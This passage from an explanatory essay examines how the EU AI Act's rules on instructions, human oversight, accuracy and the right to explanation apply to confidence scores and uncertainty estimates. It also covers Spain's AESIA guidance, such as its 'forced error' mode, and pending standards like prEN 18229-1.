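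There is a good argument that calibration belongs under point (c) too, because an operator who takes an overconfident score at face value has misjudged the output, even if she knows which features produced it. But this is an inference from the point's purpose, and a provider could reasonably reply that the text does not mention calibration.

Point (d) requires that the overseer be able to reject an output "in any particular situation". Uncertainty estimates are most useful here because they can help the overseer identify which situations deserve attention. The overseer must also be able to overrule a confident prediction, such as one with a score of 0.97, so a provider could not allow overrides only for uncertain predictions.

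It is less clear how Article 14 would apply to the Dutch screening rule, under which no radiologist reads the exams that the AI is certain about. The article requires at least two competent people to confirm a result separately only for remote biometric identification, with exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. This suggests that a person need not review every case in other systems. But the power to override the AI is of little use for an exam that nobody looks at. A hospital that adopted the screening rule would have to show how someone could step in, and why this level of oversight was enough for the risk.

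The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. For a referral rule, the provider might program the cutoff or tell the clinic how to choose one that suits its patients and the number of scans its radiologists can read.

### Instructions and declared accuracy

Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, these must always state the accuracy users can expect, the metrics used to measure it, and any known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output only "where applicable", and its performance for particular groups only "when appropriate".

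The declared accuracy describes the system as a whole and doesn't show which predictions are wrong. The duty to describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy helps a little more, because a provider that knows its model does worse on images from another make of scanner has to disclose this, even if the model is no less confident on those images.

Article 13 does not require a provider to display a confidence score, but if the provider displays one, the instructions must contain, again "where applicable", information that enables deployers to interpret the output. It is hard to see how the instructions could do that for a score of 0.9 without stating whether it is a tested probability and how often such predictions were right. Future of Life Institute's *Recital 72* supports this reading, since it justifies transparency partly as a way to help deployers understand and evaluate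 a system. However, a recital explains a law's purpose and creates no duty of its own.

Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" that stays consistent throughout the system's life. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page doesn't define "appropriate" or specify a metric. It directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, and it requires providers to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions.

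A provider could therefore declare only an AUROC, which would not reveal overconfidence or how many cancers the model misses at the clinic's cutoff. Deciding what level of accuracy is appropriate also means weighing missed cancers against false alarms.

Article 15 also requires resilience to errors, which providers may achieve through backup or fail-safe plans. Sending uncertain cases to a specialist could plausibly count as such a plan, but the Act doesn't prescribe it. Providers of systems that keep learning after release must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs affect later inputs. A referral system that learns only from the cases it refers could create such a loop.

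### What the person affected can ask for

While the duties so far serve the overseer and the deployer, Article 86 gives a right to an explanation to people affected by a decision, such as rejected loan applicants. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*).

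A list of SHAP values would not necessarily meet this standard. It shows how much each feature contributed to the model's score, but the applicant has a right to an explanation of the decision and the model's role in it. A fuller explanation might be that the model gave her a high risk score because of a missed payment, that the bank refuses applicants above a certain score, and that a loan officer reviewed the case and agreed. Feature attributions could show that the missed payment raised her score, provided they were faithful to the model.

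Article 86 does not entitle her to an uncertainty estimate, but the estimate might still matter to her, particularly if the bank's policy was to refer uncertain applications for human review and nobody reviewed hers. An honest account of the system's role would then arguably have to include the fact that the review didn't happen.

The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable consumers to challenge AI decisions effectively. That is a sensible aim for the right to explanation, but the article doesn't entitle the applicant to a new assessment or access to the evidence.

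The right also excludes Annex III systems in critical infrastructure, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. It does not cover systems that are high-risk only under Annex I. A woman recalled by a screening program that is high-risk only as a medical device would therefore have to look to other laws for an explanation, although Verboom's worry was that nobody could give her one.

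The starting date of the right to an explanation under Article 86 is uncertain. The Omnibus postponed three sections of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the right has formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed, and the exemption for older systems covers the whole Act, so few people will probably be able to use the right before December 2027.

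### How Spain's supervisor turns the duties into practice

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published some of the most detailed advice on these articles. Its guides came from a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which authorities help companies prepare systems for the market under controlled conditions. AESIA (2025) reports that the sandbox gave Spanish companies training and advice on twelve high-risk systems. The guides are not legally binding and date from before the Omnibus became law.

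To help people interpret outputs, AESIA's guide to human oversight (2025) recommends that providers describe the system from its general logic down to single decisions, adapt the language to each reader, and use counterfactuals. These are all forms of explanation, and none gives the operator an estimate of how likely a prediction is to be wrong.

AESIA's *Transparency guideline* (2025) applies these measures to a fictional system that decides which families receive financial aid. Officials can see the overall criteria, the decisions for groups of similar families, and the reasons for an individual decision. Comparing similar families could reveal unequal treatment, but it could miss an error that the system makes for all of them.

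A family refused aid would learn under what conditions it would have received it. In one example, the explanation is that the application left out a dependent relative whom the system had detected. This kind of counterfactual is especially useful because it points to a fact that someone can check and correct. The guide also advises against revealing a relative's private finances, so even a faithful explanation may have to omit the feature that most influenced the decision.

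None of the guide's twelve transparency measures is a confidence figure for a single prediction. The closest is a set of metrics that the deployer monitors over time. If these fall below minimum values, the deployer should retrain or even stop the system. This monitoring serves points (a) and (e) of Article 14 well, but an official can't use it to decide which family's file to open.

To address automation bias, AESIA suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs to see whether people catch them. For example, the system might recommend an unsuitable insulin dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor would have to reject it and enter the right one. The mode runs only in test environments, because a planted error in real use could harm a patient. Of the measures in the guide, this one comes closest to testing whether oversight works. A provider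 could make the test harder by attaching high confidence scores to some of the planted errors. However, people who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual.

AESIA also goes further than Article 14 on reviewing individual cases. It says that in high-risk uses a person should usually validate each action, even when there are many, and it discourages checking only afterwards because the harm may be hard to undo. A hospital that followed this advice could not let the AI read mammograms alone, even those it was confident about. It could still use the AI's uncertainty to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each exam.

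AESIA's *Accuracy guideline*, which advises on Article 15, states that an output should "ideally" come with a measure of its uncertainty, and notes that uncalibrated outputs don't always carry a level of confidence. It also says deployers should train staff to interpret the uncertainties associated with accuracy metrics. When a system can't guarantee its minimum accuracy, the provider should supply a way to alert a person that supervision is needed. That sounds more like an alarm for the whole system than a rule for single cases, but a provider could build both. The uncertainty measure is only a recommendation, and the guide itself is voluntary.

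The guides on transparency and accuracy also give advice that is hard to combine. To keep the aid system and an insulin pump understandable, the transparency guide recommends decision trees and linear regressions and rules out neural networks and Bayesian models, which are a common source of uncertainty estimates. The accuracy guide recommends an ensemble to estimate uncertainty in a system that ranks employees for promotion, but an ensemble of decision trees is a decision forest, which the transparency guide also classes as a black box. One solution is an ensemble of linear regressions, because their average is itself a linear regression and the provider can still measure how far their predictions differ.

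### Standards still to come

Technical standards may settle some of what the articles leave open. Once the EU's Official Journal publishes a reference to a standard, authorities presume that providers who follow it meet the duties it covers (the "presumption of conformity"). Providers may choose another route, but must then show that it is adequate.

The most relevant standard is prEN 18229-1, a draft European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. In December 2025, AESIA described it as under development. In July 2026, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* explained that the postponement would give the standards committee time to publish its work. The Omnibus also directs the Commission to request the standards "without undue delay".

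Providers will have a strong reason to build whatever the final standard specifies. If it requires them to test confidence scores against real outcomes and explain the results to operators, calibration could become routine without any change to the Act. If it requires only explanations to help operators interpret outputs, a provider could comply with a display that never warns them that a prediction is doubtful.
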